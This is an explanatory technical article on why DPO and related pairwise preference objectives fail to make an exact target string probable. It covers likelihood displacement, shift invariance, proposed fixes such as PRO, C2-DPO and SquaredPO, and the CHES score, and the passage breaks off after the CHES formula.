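# Why pairwise preference objectives struggle to teach exact reproduction

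## How supervised and preference training treat a target answer

Pairwise preference training uses two answers to each prompt, one marked as better, and shifts the language model towards the better one. The best-known method, still in wide use, is direct preference optimization (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the later training of a modern language model into supervised fine-tuning, which teaches formatting and basic instruction-following; preference training, which mostly affects style; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

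Comparisons work well for teaching style, which is a matter of degree. Some tasks instead require the model to produce a target output, meaning an exact string or a form fixed by an exact rule. For example, a legal notice has to appear word for word, or a date has to follow one format. Preference training can do well by its own measure and still leave the target output improbable. This happens because of how a language model assigns probability to an answer, and which probabilities supervised and preference training each act on.

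### The probability of a whole answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A decoding method picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it, $y_{<t}$:

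$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The sum on the right is the log probability of the answer. It is zero for an answer the model is certain to produce and negative for any other answer, and each drop of about 0.69 halves the probability. Computing it requires no sampling, because one pass over the prompt and the known answer gives the probability of each answer token given the tokens before it.

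To reproduce a string reliably, a model must give every correct token a very high probability, because the token probabilities multiply. If it gives each correct token in a 40-token target (a sentence or two of English) a probability of 0.99, it reproduces the whole string 67% of the time. At 0.9 per token, it does so 1.5% of the time. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) gives the probability at 0.9 per token as about 0.5% for 50 tokens and 0.0027% for 100. If even one token has a probability of 0.01, the probability of the whole string cannot exceed 1%, however likely the other tokens are.

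All these figures assume sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so exact reproduction is much easier because each target token only has to rank first. The 40-token string at 0.9 per token appears 1.5% of the time under sampling and every time under greedy decoding. Even 0.4 per token would be enough for greedy decoding if no other token were more probable, although sampling would then produce the string less than once in a thousand trillion attempts.

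Greedy decoding fails to reproduce a passage exactly if the correct token ranks second at even one position. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, traced a case in Pythia 12B, an open research model. They gave it the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50. The correct token ranked first at 36 positions in a row and then second. Greedy decoding chose the wrong token there and diverged from the passage, while sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produced the exact text 16.2% of the time. Greedy and sampling tests can therefore disagree in either direction, and a report of exact reproduction means little unless it names the decoding method.

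When the target is a rule rather than a specific string, many strings may satisfy it, and the probability of compliance is the sum of their probabilities. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Under Llama 1 13B, the exact wording of a passage had a probability of 0.143, while that wording and two near-copies had a combined probability of 0.358. The model would therefore be about two and a half times as likely to satisfy a rule that accepted all three as to reproduce the exact text.

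### What supervised fine-tuning does to the target

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each token of a given answer. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative log probability of that answer, averaged over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts and answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

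The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average. For a single target, the loss reaches zero only when the model gives the whole string a probability of 1. The 40-token string has a loss of 0.40 when each token has probability 0.99 and 4.21 when each has probability 0.9, so the loss falls as the probability of sampling the whole string rises.

The supervised loss is also largest on the tokens the model predicts poorly. If the model assigns probability 0.9 to each of 39 tokens in a string and 0.01 to one more, that one token contributes 4.6 to the loss, more than the other 39 combined. The training data doesn't need to include wrong answers. The probabilities at each position sum to 1, so raising the correct token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

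SFT requires someone to supply the answer, which is a real burden when the goal is a good summary or a helpful reply. Rafailov and colleagues give this as a reason to learn from preferences, because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert one. That reason is much weaker for exact reproduction, where the correct answer exists before training starts.

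### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$; the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing". To turn such pairs into a training signal, most methods borrow a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a judge preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two scores:

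$$\Pr(\text{judge prefers } y_w) = \sigma(d), \qquad d = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Here $d$ is the lead of $y_w$ over $y_l$ in score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 for $y_w$ gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change this probability.

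Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, uses this model in stages. Developers first fine-tune the language model on good answers. They then train a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$ with weights $\phi$, to give preferred answers higher scores than rejected ones, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l))$ over the pairs. In the last stage the language model writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximize

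$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Without the penalty, the model could drift toward answers for which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or settle on a few high-scoring answers.

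DPO reaches the same objective without a reward model and without reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from a known result: for any reward $r$, the model that maximizes the expression above is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words, the best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies up those of high-reward answers. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1, but that sum is too expensive to compute in practice. Solving for the reward gives

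$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\Delta^*(y) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

Here $\Delta^*(y)$ is how much higher the answer's log probability is under the best model than under the reference model. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share it, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the judge's preferences in terms of language-model probabilities alone. Putting the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative logarithm yields the DPO loss for one pair, which training averages over the dataset:

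$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta_\theta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The difference in the inner brackets is the margin, which measures how much more the log probability of the preferred answer has risen, relative to the reference model, than that of the rejected one. The DPO loss falls as the margin grows. At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 10 lowers the loss to 0.31 and a margin of 30 lowers it to about 0.05. A margin of 10 is already a large shift, since it means the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's has grown about 22,000-fold.

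The SFT loss contains the log probability of the target by itself, whereas the DPO loss contains it only as one term in a difference between log probabilities. Any loss built on such a difference is a pairwise preference objective. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, by Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, introduces another example, identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that pulls the margin of every pair towards the same value, $1/(2\beta)$.

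Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before preference training. Rafailov and colleagues use an existing SFT model as the reference model for DPO if there is one, and otherwise create the reference by running SFT on the preferred answers. The model may therefore have already been trained with SFT on a target output before DPO uses that output as a preferred answer. Some developers also keep an SFT loss on the preferred answer during preference training.

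### Four measurements that are easy to confuse

A training run can look successful on one measure and poor on another. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a popular open-source training program, lists more than a dozen logged metrics, several of which sound like evidence that the model has learned the preferred answer.

Of these quantities, the margin is closest to the loss. The program multiplies it by $\beta$ before logging it, so a reported margin of 1 at $\beta = 0.1$ is a margin of 10 as defined here. The margin is the difference between two changes in log probability, so it does not show where either log probability started.

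The share of pairs ranked correctly can be measured in two ways. The program counts a pair as correct when its margin is above zero, meaning that the preferred answer has become more likely relative to the rejected one since the start of training. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this accuracy falls short of the best achievable by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the square root of the excess loss, so a low loss guarantees a good result. The other measure requires the preferred answer to be more likely than the rejected one, which they note a positive margin does not guarantee.

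The second version measures whether the preferred answer has overtaken the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) counted a pair as correct only if the trained model gave the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models it examined, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common datasets. These are small models from 2023 and early 2024, and length accounts for some of the shortfall, because preferred answers tend to be longer, which lowers their probability. Correcting for length raised Zephyr's score on one dataset from 42% to 54%, still close to the 50% expected by chance. Chen and colleagues consider the second version more important in practice, because users receive samples from the model, not from its ratio to a reference.

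The log probability of the preferred answer determines how often sampling produces that answer. It involves no comparison, and the program logs it separately from the margin. The program's list of metrics does not include exact match, a test that an output passes only if it equals the target token for token. The nearest metric is token accuracy, the share of positions where the model's most likely token matches the preferred answer's, given the correct preceding tokens. If token accuracy is 100% for an answer, greedy decoding reproduces it exactly. At 99%, with errors scattered at random, about a third of 40-token answers contain at least one error.

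A hypothetical example shows how much the four measures can differ. Suppose the reference model gives a 40-token target a log probability of −30 and the rejected answer −25, and preference training moves these to −28 and −45. The margin is 22, which is excellent, and the pair now counts as correct in both versions. The target's log probability has also risen by 2, making the target about seven times as probable as before. But sampling would still produce it less than once in a trillion attempts, and greedy decoding would produce it only if each of its 40 tokens ranked first.

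The preferred answer gained some probability in that example, but it can also lose probability while the loss improves, an effect called likelihood displacement. Hugging Face warns that DPO typically widens the margin by making the rejected answer less likely, and Lambert writes that both answers often lose probability, with the rejected one losing more. Anyone who needs an exact string or format therefore needs to know when a wide margin and a high share of correctly ranked pairs don't make the preferred answer probable or produce an exact match.

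## What the preference loss leaves undetermined

The DPO loss depends on the two answers in a pair only through the margin. Suppose training multiplies the probabilities of both answers by the same factor, which adds one constant $c$ to both log probabilities. The constant cancels:

$$[\Delta_\theta(y_w) + c] - [\Delta_\theta(y_l) + c] = \Delta_\theta(y_w) - \Delta_\theta(y_l).$$

Adding the same constant to both responses' log probabilities leaves the margin, and therefore the loss, unchanged. This property, called shift invariance, holds for any loss that depends on the two log probabilities only through their difference. IPO also has this property, since it sets a target for the gap but not for either log probability. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls the resulting problem likelihood underdetermination.

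Take a prompt for which the reference model gives the target a probability of 0.10 and the rejected answer the same, with $\beta = 0.1$. Here are two places where training could end:

| | Start | Target common | Target rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the rejected answer | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |
| Probability of all other answers | 0.80 | 0.394 | 0.9899 |
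| Margin | 0 | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.489 | 0.489 |

In both endings the target is 100 times as probable as the rejected answer, so the margin is $\log 100$ and the loss is 0.489. Yet sampling produces the target 60% of the time in one case and 1% of the time in the other. The loss would be the same for any target probability from almost zero to 0.99, as long as the ratio stayed at 100.

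The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, has a similar blind spot. For one pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

where $m$ is the margin. The factor in front of the brackets sets how strongly the pair pulls on the model. It is 0.05 at the start of training and 0.039 in both endings of the example. At a margin of 100 it is below 0.000005, even if the target has a probability of one in a million. SFT has no such factor. Its pull on a token fades only as that token's own probability approaches 1.

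### Why the KL penalty does not fix the level

DPO can let the target's probability drop from 0.10 to 0.01 for no reason, even though the KL penalty in the objective behind it covers every possible answer. At the RLHF optimum, an answer's log probability changes by $r(x,y)/\beta - \log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ grows when the other answers have high rewards, so it determines whether the pair as a whole gains or loses probability, but the DPO derivation cancels it.

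Suppose every answer except the target and the rejected answer has a reward of 0. If the target has a reward of 0.25 and the rejected answer −0.21, the model that maximizes the full RLHF objective gives the target a probability of 0.60. If their rewards are −0.25 and −0.71, it gives the target a probability of 0.01. The rewards differ by 0.46 in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the judge will choose the target 61% of the time in both. No number of comparisons between these two answers could reveal whether the target is better or worse than all the others. In exact reproduction, the developer knows that the target is better than every other answer, but a preference pair can't record that.

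A separate reward model trained on the same pairs lacks the same evidence, but it can score any answer, and the reinforcement learning stage uses it to score answers that the language model samples. Those scores may be wrong, but they determine how the pair ranks against other answers. Standard DPO has no such sampling step. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* makes the related criticism that the usual argument for DPO relies on unstated assumptions about how well the data cover the answers the trained model will give.

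Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, turned this into a proof. They changed the RLHF objective so that the penalty applies only to the answers in the dataset, typically two per prompt, and leaves all others free. They then repeated the DPO derivation and arrived at exactly the same loss. To see why, consider moving a little probability from the best unseen answer, whose reward is $\hat r$, to an answer $y$ in the dataset. At the optimum this can bring no gain, which requires

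$$r(x,y) - \hat r = \beta\,[\Delta(y) + 1], \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{-1}\, e^{\,(r(x,y)-\hat r)/\beta}.$$

Both $\hat r$ and the extra 1 are the same for the two answers in a pair, so they cancel in the difference, as $Z(x)$ did, leaving the DPO loss.

The optimum of this altered objective is quite different from the RLHF optimum, though. If some unseen answer has a reward at least as high as that of $y$, the last factor is at most 1, and the probability of $y$ ends at no more than $1/e$ of its reference value, or about 37%. This limit applies to both preferred and rejected answers, so in the example neither could end above 0.037. The truncated penalty can go below zero, unlike the full KL penalty, which also includes the probability that moves from the pair to other answers. The truncated objective therefore improves when both answers become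 less likely.

Because of its condition about unseen answers, the result of Asadi and colleagues does not imply that a correctly scored target must lose probability. A request such as "write a helpful reply" almost surely has a better answer than the two in the dataset, but no answer is better than the target when the task is exact reproduction. If the reward reflected this and put the target more than $\beta$ above every unseen answer, the formula would raise the target's probability. However, DPO receives no scores, and its loss is also consistent with rewards that put the target far below some unseen string.

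### Minimizers that almost never produce the target

The target fares worse at the lowest possible loss than in the equal-loss endings compared so far. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) studied a simplified case in which the model can set the probability of each answer separately and no answer appears in more than one pair. Since the winner of each pair then never loses, nothing in the data limits its margin. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so every minimizer has an infinite margin.

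An infinite margin requires only that the rejected answer's probability go to zero while the preferred answer's stays above zero. Fisch and colleagues prove that every such distribution minimizes the loss. The preferred answers may together have nearly all the probability, or they may have almost none, with the rest on strings that appear nowhere in the training data. Changing $\beta$ can slow the approach to these distributions, but it doesn't change which distributions minimize the loss.

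For a finite example, suppose both answers again start at a probability of 0.10, and the target falls to one in a million while the rejected answer falls to $10^{-26}$. The DPO loss is then 0.01, far below the 0.489 for the ending in which the target has a probability of 0.60, even though the model now almost never produces the target.

To show where the lost probability might go, Fisch and colleagues analyzed a bag-of-words model, which gives each token a single probability regardless of its position. Suppose the preferred answer is "pay by Friday" and the rejected one is "pay by Monday". The words "pay" and "by" cancel because both answers contain them, so DPO raises "Friday" and lowers "Monday". Eventually the model puts nearly all its probability on "Friday Friday Friday", and "pay by Friday" becomes improbable because it needs the other two words. They prove that an upper bound on the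 preferred answer's probability falls at every step, and that the probability falls faster when the two answers are similar. Someone teaching an exact string would naturally choose a near miss as the rejected answer, so this case is close to training for exact reproduction. However, the bag-of-words model is much simpler than a real language model, which conditions each token on the earlier ones and can learn that "Friday" belongs only after "pay by".

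The loss can also fall while the rejected answer remains more probable than the target. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) examines reference models that strongly favour the rejected answer. Suppose the target starts with a log probability of −30 and the rejected answer with −10. A margin of 15 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.20, but the rejected answer is still about 150 times as probable as the target. A developer teaching a string the model would otherwise almost never write may well start from a gap like this.

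Yang and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that DPO and RLHF optimize the same objective only if the RLHF optimum itself ranks every preferred answer above the rejected one. This is harder to accept, because the algebra linking rewards to log probabilities holds whichever answer the optimum ranks higher. They acknowledge that RLHF can also end with the rejected answer ahead, because its KL penalty keeps the model close to a poor reference model. The failure they identify matters to anyone who needs the target to outrank the rejected answer, but both methods share it. It also differs from the failure Fisch and colleagues found. If a pair's label never varied and training could continue forever, the growing margin would eventually make the target more probable than the rejected answer, but the target's own probability could still be close to zero.

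### Bringing the other answers back into the loss

Guo and colleagues locate the source of underdetermination by splitting the DPO loss into two parts. Write $z$ for $\beta$ times the margin. For one labelled pair, the split is

$$-\log \sigma(z) \;=\; \underbrace{-\tfrac{1}{2}z}_{\text{optimizer}} \;+\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(z) - \log\sigma(-z)\big]}_{\text{regularizer}}.$$

The optimizer rewards a wider margin without limit. Because it is linear, it separates into one term for each answer, so the method can use ratings of single answers as well as comparisons. The regularizer counteracts this push toward a wider margin, since it is smallest when $z$ is zero, where the probabilities of the two answers have the same ratio as under the reference model.

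Swapping the preferred and rejected answers leaves the regularizer unchanged, so computing it requires no label. It can therefore apply to any two answers, including ones nobody has compared, and in its complete form it covers all possible answers. Ordinary DPO computes it only for the labelled pair, and Guo and colleagues identify this simplification as the cause of underdetermination.

Restoring the complete regularizer removes the freedom to shift the probabilities of the target and the rejected answer together. If both lose 90% of their probability, the gap between them stays the same, but their gaps to all other answers change, and the regularizer depends on those gaps too. Only an equal shift to all answers would preserve every gap, which is impossible because the probabilities must still sum to 1. The regularizer therefore removes this freedom only if its comparisons connect the labelled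 answers to everything else the model could produce.

No program can enumerate all possible answers, so proximalized preference optimization (PRO), the method Guo and colleagues propose, groups the unseen ones into a single "hyper response" that gets whatever probability the listed answers leave over. In the example, the hyper response starts at 0.80 and ends at 0.394 when the target ends at 0.60, or at 0.9899 when the target ends at 0.01. Comparing it with each of the two answers adds a penalty, measured from the regularizer's lowest value, of about 0.013 in the first case and 0.070 in the second. The two endings no longer tie, and the one with the more probable target has the lower loss.

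Guo and colleagues report that PRO outperformed existing methods on pairwise comparisons, binary good-or-bad labels and numerical scores. With long answers, the hyper response holds nearly all the probability before and after training, so the comparison with it mostly penalizes an answer for moving away from its own reference probability. This penalty guards against collapse, but it also limits exact reproduction, because it restrains the very large increase in probability that a string would need if the reference model gave it a probability of one in a trillion.

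Asadi and colleagues take a more direct route and add a penalty on the pair's total movement:

$$\lambda\,\big[\Delta_\theta(y_w) + \Delta_\theta(y_l)\big]^2.$$

A common shift changes this sum, so the loss is no longer shift-invariant. With the weight used in the experiments, $\lambda = 0.0002$, the penalty is 0.0002 when the target ends at 0.60 and 0.017 when it ends at 0.01. Another version tested in the paper requires the two probabilities to keep the same total as under the reference model. It would be a poor choice for exact reproduction because it caps the target in the example at 0.20.

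In tests on models of up to 13 billion parameters, a judging model preferred answers from versions of this method to those from ordinary DPO. But Asadi and colleagues also observed that raising the preferred answer's probability did not always give the best model, and that the best results usually came from raising the probability of some answers outside the dataset. This makes sense for summaries and chat, where the preferred answer is one of many good replies, but when only one string is correct, every answer outside the dataset is an error.

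### Changing the penalty itself

Another line of work replaces the KL divergence. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, start from a general family of penalties. For an answer whose probability is $t$ times its reference value, the penalty is $f(t)$, weighted by the reference probability and summed over answers. The choice $f(t) = t \log t$ gives the KL divergence. Other choices lead to a DPO-like loss in which the derivative $f'(t)$ takes the place of the log ratio:

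$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w) - \beta f'(t_l)\big).$$

This derivation requires $f'(t)$ to go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, at least for reasonably smooth $f$. Every answer then has positive probability at the optimum, so no zero probabilities appear in the formula.

Their Lemma 1 extends the earlier finding about DPO to this whole family, showing that penalizing all answers gives the same loss as penalizing only those in the dataset. Lemma 2 describes the optimum when the penalty covers only the dataset. It assumes, as before, that some unseen answer has a reward at least as high as each answer in the dataset. If $f$ has a unique minimum at $t = c \le 1$, then each dataset answer's probability at the optimum is at most $c$ times its reference probability. The function $t \log t$ has its minimum at $1/e$, which gives the factor of 0.37 for DPO.

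This suggests choosing an $f$ whose lowest point is at 1 or above, so that the penalty no longer favours lowering the probabilities of both answers. Pipano and colleagues call such a function displacement-resistant. They prove that the condition is necessary for preventing displacement but say they have not proved it sufficient.

Their own loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at exactly 1. The resulting loss looks like DPO with a separate $\beta$ for each answer, equal to the original $\beta$ divided by $t$. If the preferred answer's probability halves, its $\beta$ doubles, which is meant to counteract a further fall. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model from 2024, on about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and compared the results with those of DPO and of χPO, an earlier variant whose $f$ has its lowest point in between. GPT-4o judged summaries from each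 trained model against summaries from the original one:

| Loss | Lowest point of $f$ | Win rate after 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.37 | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| χPO | 0.57 | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| SquaredPO | 1 | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

Preferred summaries still lost probability under SquaredPO, though they lost less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. The two methods differed more in whether the losses continued. Among preferred summaries that became less likely in the first epoch (one pass through the data), 99.6% kept losing probability in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. With a much smaller model, Qwen2 0.5B Instruct, and a different dataset, the shares were 35.6% and 1.6%. Pipano and colleagues did not tune the settings for SquaredPO, which may have held it back, and it roughly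 matched DPO on two general chat benchmarks.

These are good results for stability, but they don't make SquaredPO a method for teaching exact strings. Its $f'(t)$ equals $(\log t)/t$, which peaks when $t$ is about 2.7. If the rejected answer's probability stays fixed, pushing the target beyond 2.7 times its reference probability increases the loss. In the example, the loss is also lower for the wrong ending. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 0.009 when the target ends at 0.60 and practically zero when the target ends at 0.01, because the drop in the rejected answer's probability outweighs the change in the target's. Breaking shift invariance is therefore not enough, because it also matters which probability levels the new loss favours.

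### From permitted endings to trained models

Shift invariance follows from algebra alone and holds for any model, but the other results require further assumptions. Fisch and colleagues derive their minimizers by assuming that the model can adjust each answer independently, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all answers, so changing one answer's probability changes many others. The bounds of Asadi and colleagues and of Pipano and colleagues describe exact optima of an objective that ignores unseen answers. Pipano and colleagues note that their theory does not cover how training proceeds.

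Real training runs start at the reference model and stop after a limited number of steps, often well short of any minimum. *Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* argues that the constraints present in any practical training run can obscure the link between DPO and RLHF. This weakens the case for DPO's theoretical guarantees and, equally, the case for expecting real runs to end up at its worst minimizers.

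In the case that Fisch and colleagues studied, $\beta$ does not affect which distributions minimize the loss, but it can affect the model that training produces. Asadi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model with several values of $\beta$ and used 32 sampled answers per prompt to estimate its KL divergence from the reference model. Larger values of $\beta$ kept the model closer to the reference. Both findings can hold because a $\beta$ that only slows the drift still affects the result when training ends early. Asadi and colleagues also suggest that DPO gives a model little incentive to move probability among answers very unlike those in the dataset.

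The starting point also matters. If SFT has already raised the target's probability to 0.95 and left the rejected answer at 0.04, DPO can reach the same margin of 4.61 by cutting the rejected answer to 0.0004 without changing the target. It can also reach that margin with the target at 0.01 if the rejected answer falls even further. The loss is 0.489 in both cases, so the outcome a run approaches depends on how each gradient step changes the two probabilities.

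## Why training can lower the probability of the preferred answer

Each gradient step on a preference pair pushes the log probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The downward push can also lower the preferred answer's probability, because the network computes both probabilities with the same weights. Single-token answers are enough to show when this happens.

### When every token has its own score

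A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score. It converts the scores to probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Suppose training could adjust every score separately. The margin then grows fastest if a step raises the preferred token's score by a small amount $\varepsilon$, lowers the rejected token's score by the same amount and leaves all other scores alone. With $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the current probabilities of the preferred and rejected tokens, the log probabilities change by

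$$\Delta \log p_w = \varepsilon\,(1 - p_w + p_l), \qquad \Delta \log p_l = -\varepsilon\,(1 + p_w - p_l).$$

The first change is positive because $p_w$ is below 1. Larger steps have the same effect, so when the scores are independent, training on one pair cannot make the preferred token less likely.

Suppose a model replies to a prompt with "No" with probability 0.6, "Yes" with probability 0.3 and "Never" with probability 0.1, and is trained on a pair in which "No" is preferred to "Never". Per unit of $\varepsilon$, the log probability of "No" rises by 0.5, while that of "Never" falls by 1.5 and that of "Yes" falls by 0.5.

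### When tokens share a hidden state

Real models condense the prompt and the text so far into a vector, the hidden state $h$, rather than storing a separate score for each token in each context. The score of a token $v$ is the inner product $u_v \cdot h$, where $u_v$ is the token's own vector. An inner product is large when two vectors point the same way, so a change in $h$ raises the scores of all tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the change.

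The effect appears in a simplified model whose hidden state is a single number, $h$. The token vectors are 1 for No, 2 for Never and −1 for Yes, and a fixed bias added to each score makes the starting probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 again. As $h$ rises, each token's log probability changes at a rate equal to its own vector minus the probability-weighted average of the vectors. That average is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 1 = 0.5$, so the log probability of No changes at a rate of +0.5, Never at +1.5 and Yes at −1.5.

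Raising $h$ would make No more likely, but it would help Never three times as much and shrink the margin. A preference step therefore lowers $h$, which reverses all three signs:

| Rate of change in log probability | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scores | +0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Shared hidden state | −0.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

The margin grows in both rows. In the second row, No loses probability and Yes gains it, although Yes is not in the pair. If $h$ falls by one unit, No drops from 0.60 to 0.21 and Never from 0.10 to 0.013, while Yes rises from 0.30 to 0.78. SFT on No would have raised $h$.

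Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, introduced the term likelihood displacement and observed this shift from No to Yes in real models. To find its cause, they simplified the model by treating the hidden state after each possible piece of text as a free parameter that training can adjust directly, along with the token vectors. In a real network, shared layers produce the hidden states. They also assumed very small training steps, which turns training into a continuous process with a rate of change at each time $t$.

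Their Theorem 1 covers training on a single pair of one-token answers. In the notation used here, its full version is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p_w = \kappa\Big[A - (1 - p_w + p_l)\,u_w\cdot u_l - \sum_{z \ne w,l} p_z\,u_z\cdot(u_w - u_l)\Big],$$

$$A = (1-p_w)\lVert u_w\rVert^2 + p_l\lVert u_l\rVert^2 + (1-p_w+p_l)\lVert h\rVert^2.$$

The factor $\kappa$ is positive and $A$ is never negative, so only the other two terms can lower the preferred token's probability. One grows when the vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens align, and the other when the vectors of likely tokens outside the pair align with $u_w - u_l$.

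In the example, $A$ is $0.8 + 0.5h^2$, and the other two terms subtract 1.0 and 0.3, for a total of $-0.5 + 0.5h^2$. The $0.5h^2$ term comes from training the token vectors, which the example held fixed. If training also changes them, the probability of No falls only when $h$ is between −1 and 1.

Theorem 2 identifies which tokens gain. For any token $z$ outside the pair,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p_z = \kappa\,\big[u_z\cdot(u_w - u_l) + c\big],$$

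where $c$ is the same for every such token. The winners are the tokens whose vectors point most strongly along $u_w - u_l$. In the example this difference is −1, which is the vector for Yes. Subtracting $u_l$ removes much of what two similar tokens have in common, and Razin and colleagues found that what remains often has a large component at right angles to $u_w$. Token vectors tend to encode meaning, so this may explain why probability can move to a token that means something unrelated or opposite.

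The drop in the preferred answer's probability depends on the hidden state changing during training. Razin and colleagues also prove that if the hidden state stays fixed and training updates only the token vectors, the probability of a one-token preferred answer never decreases.

### Longer answers and the CHES score

Theorem 3 extends the result to answers of many tokens. Write $h^w_k$ for the hidden state from which the model predicts token $k$ of the preferred answer, and $h^l_k$ for its counterpart in the rejected answer. The terms for token vectors remain, applied to the first token at which the answers differ, and the bracket gains two sums:

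$$-\sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \alpha^-_{kk'}\; h^w_k\cdot h^l_{k'} \;+\; \sum_{k}\sum_{k'} \alpha^+_{kk'}\; h^w_k\cdot h^w_{k'}.$$

Each coefficient is the inner product of the model's prediction errors at two positions, and lies between −2 and 2. The error at a position is a vector with one entry per vocabulary token. Each entry is 1 for the correct token or 0 for any other, minus the probability the model assigns to that token. When a coefficient in the first sum is positive, similar hidden states in the two answers push the preferred answer's probability down.

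Razin and colleagues found that most coefficients were positive across three models and two datasets, so they set them all to 1. This yields the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_k h^w_k, \quad H_l = \sum_k h^l_k.$$

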